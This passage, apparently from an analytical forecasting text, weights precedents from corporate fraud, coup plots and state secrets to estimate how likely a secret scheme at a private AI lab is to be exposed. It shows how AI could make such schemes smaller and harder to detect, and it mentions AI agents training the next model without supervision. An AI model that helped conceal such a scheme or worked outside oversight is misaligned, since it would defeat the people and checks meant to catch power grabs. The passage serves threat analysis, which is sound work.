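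### Combining several classes of precedent

A forecaster who is unsure which class of precedents fits a scheme can weight each class by how well it seems to match, which depends partly on the stage the scheme has reached. The weights add up to 100 percent. The forecaster then multiplies each class's chance of exposure by its weight and adds the results to get a combined estimate.

Suppose a scheme at a private lab takes two years and 20 people know about it. Using fraud as the precedent gives about a one in six chance that someone exposes it in that time, and using coup plots gives about one in three. For state secrets, a leak rate of 1 in 1,000 per person per year gives about 4 percent over the 40 person-years.

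| Class | Weight | Chance of exposure | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate fraud | 40% | 17% | 6.8 points |
| Coup plots | 35% | 33% | 11.6 points |
| State secrets | 25% | 4% | 1.0 points |
| Combined | 100% | | about 19% |

The state-secrets figure counts only insiders, while the other two include auditors and police, so the true combined chance may be slightly higher. The choice of weights affects the result more. If the forecaster gives state secrets a weight of 60 percent and the other two classes 20 percent each, the combined chance falls to about 12 percent. Giving coup plots the 60 percent instead raises it to about 24 percent, and no data can show which weighting is right.

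The chances in the table are uncertain too. The confidence interval for fraud runs from 12 to 22 percent over two years, and a reasonable range for coup plots is 15 to 60 percent. If the leak rate could be ten times higher or lower, the range for state secrets is 0.4 to 33 percent. With the original weights, the weighted average is 10 percent using all the low figures and 38 percent using all the high ones.

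The average also depends on whether AI makes much smaller schemes possible. Under the leak formula, a scheme with ten people lasting three months has a 0.25 percent chance of exposure. If the forecaster sees a 30 percent chance that the leaders will need only that many people and that much time, the overall average drops from 19 to about 14 percent. That average is too low for the 20-person scheme and more than 50 times too high for the ten-person one.

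A forecaster who has to give a single probability still needs an average. For most other purposes, a range from below 1 percent to about one in three, with reasons for the low and high ends, is easier to defend. A reader can then move towards the coup figure if the leaders turn out to be approaching generals, or towards the bottom of the range if AI agents turn out to be training the next model without supervision.
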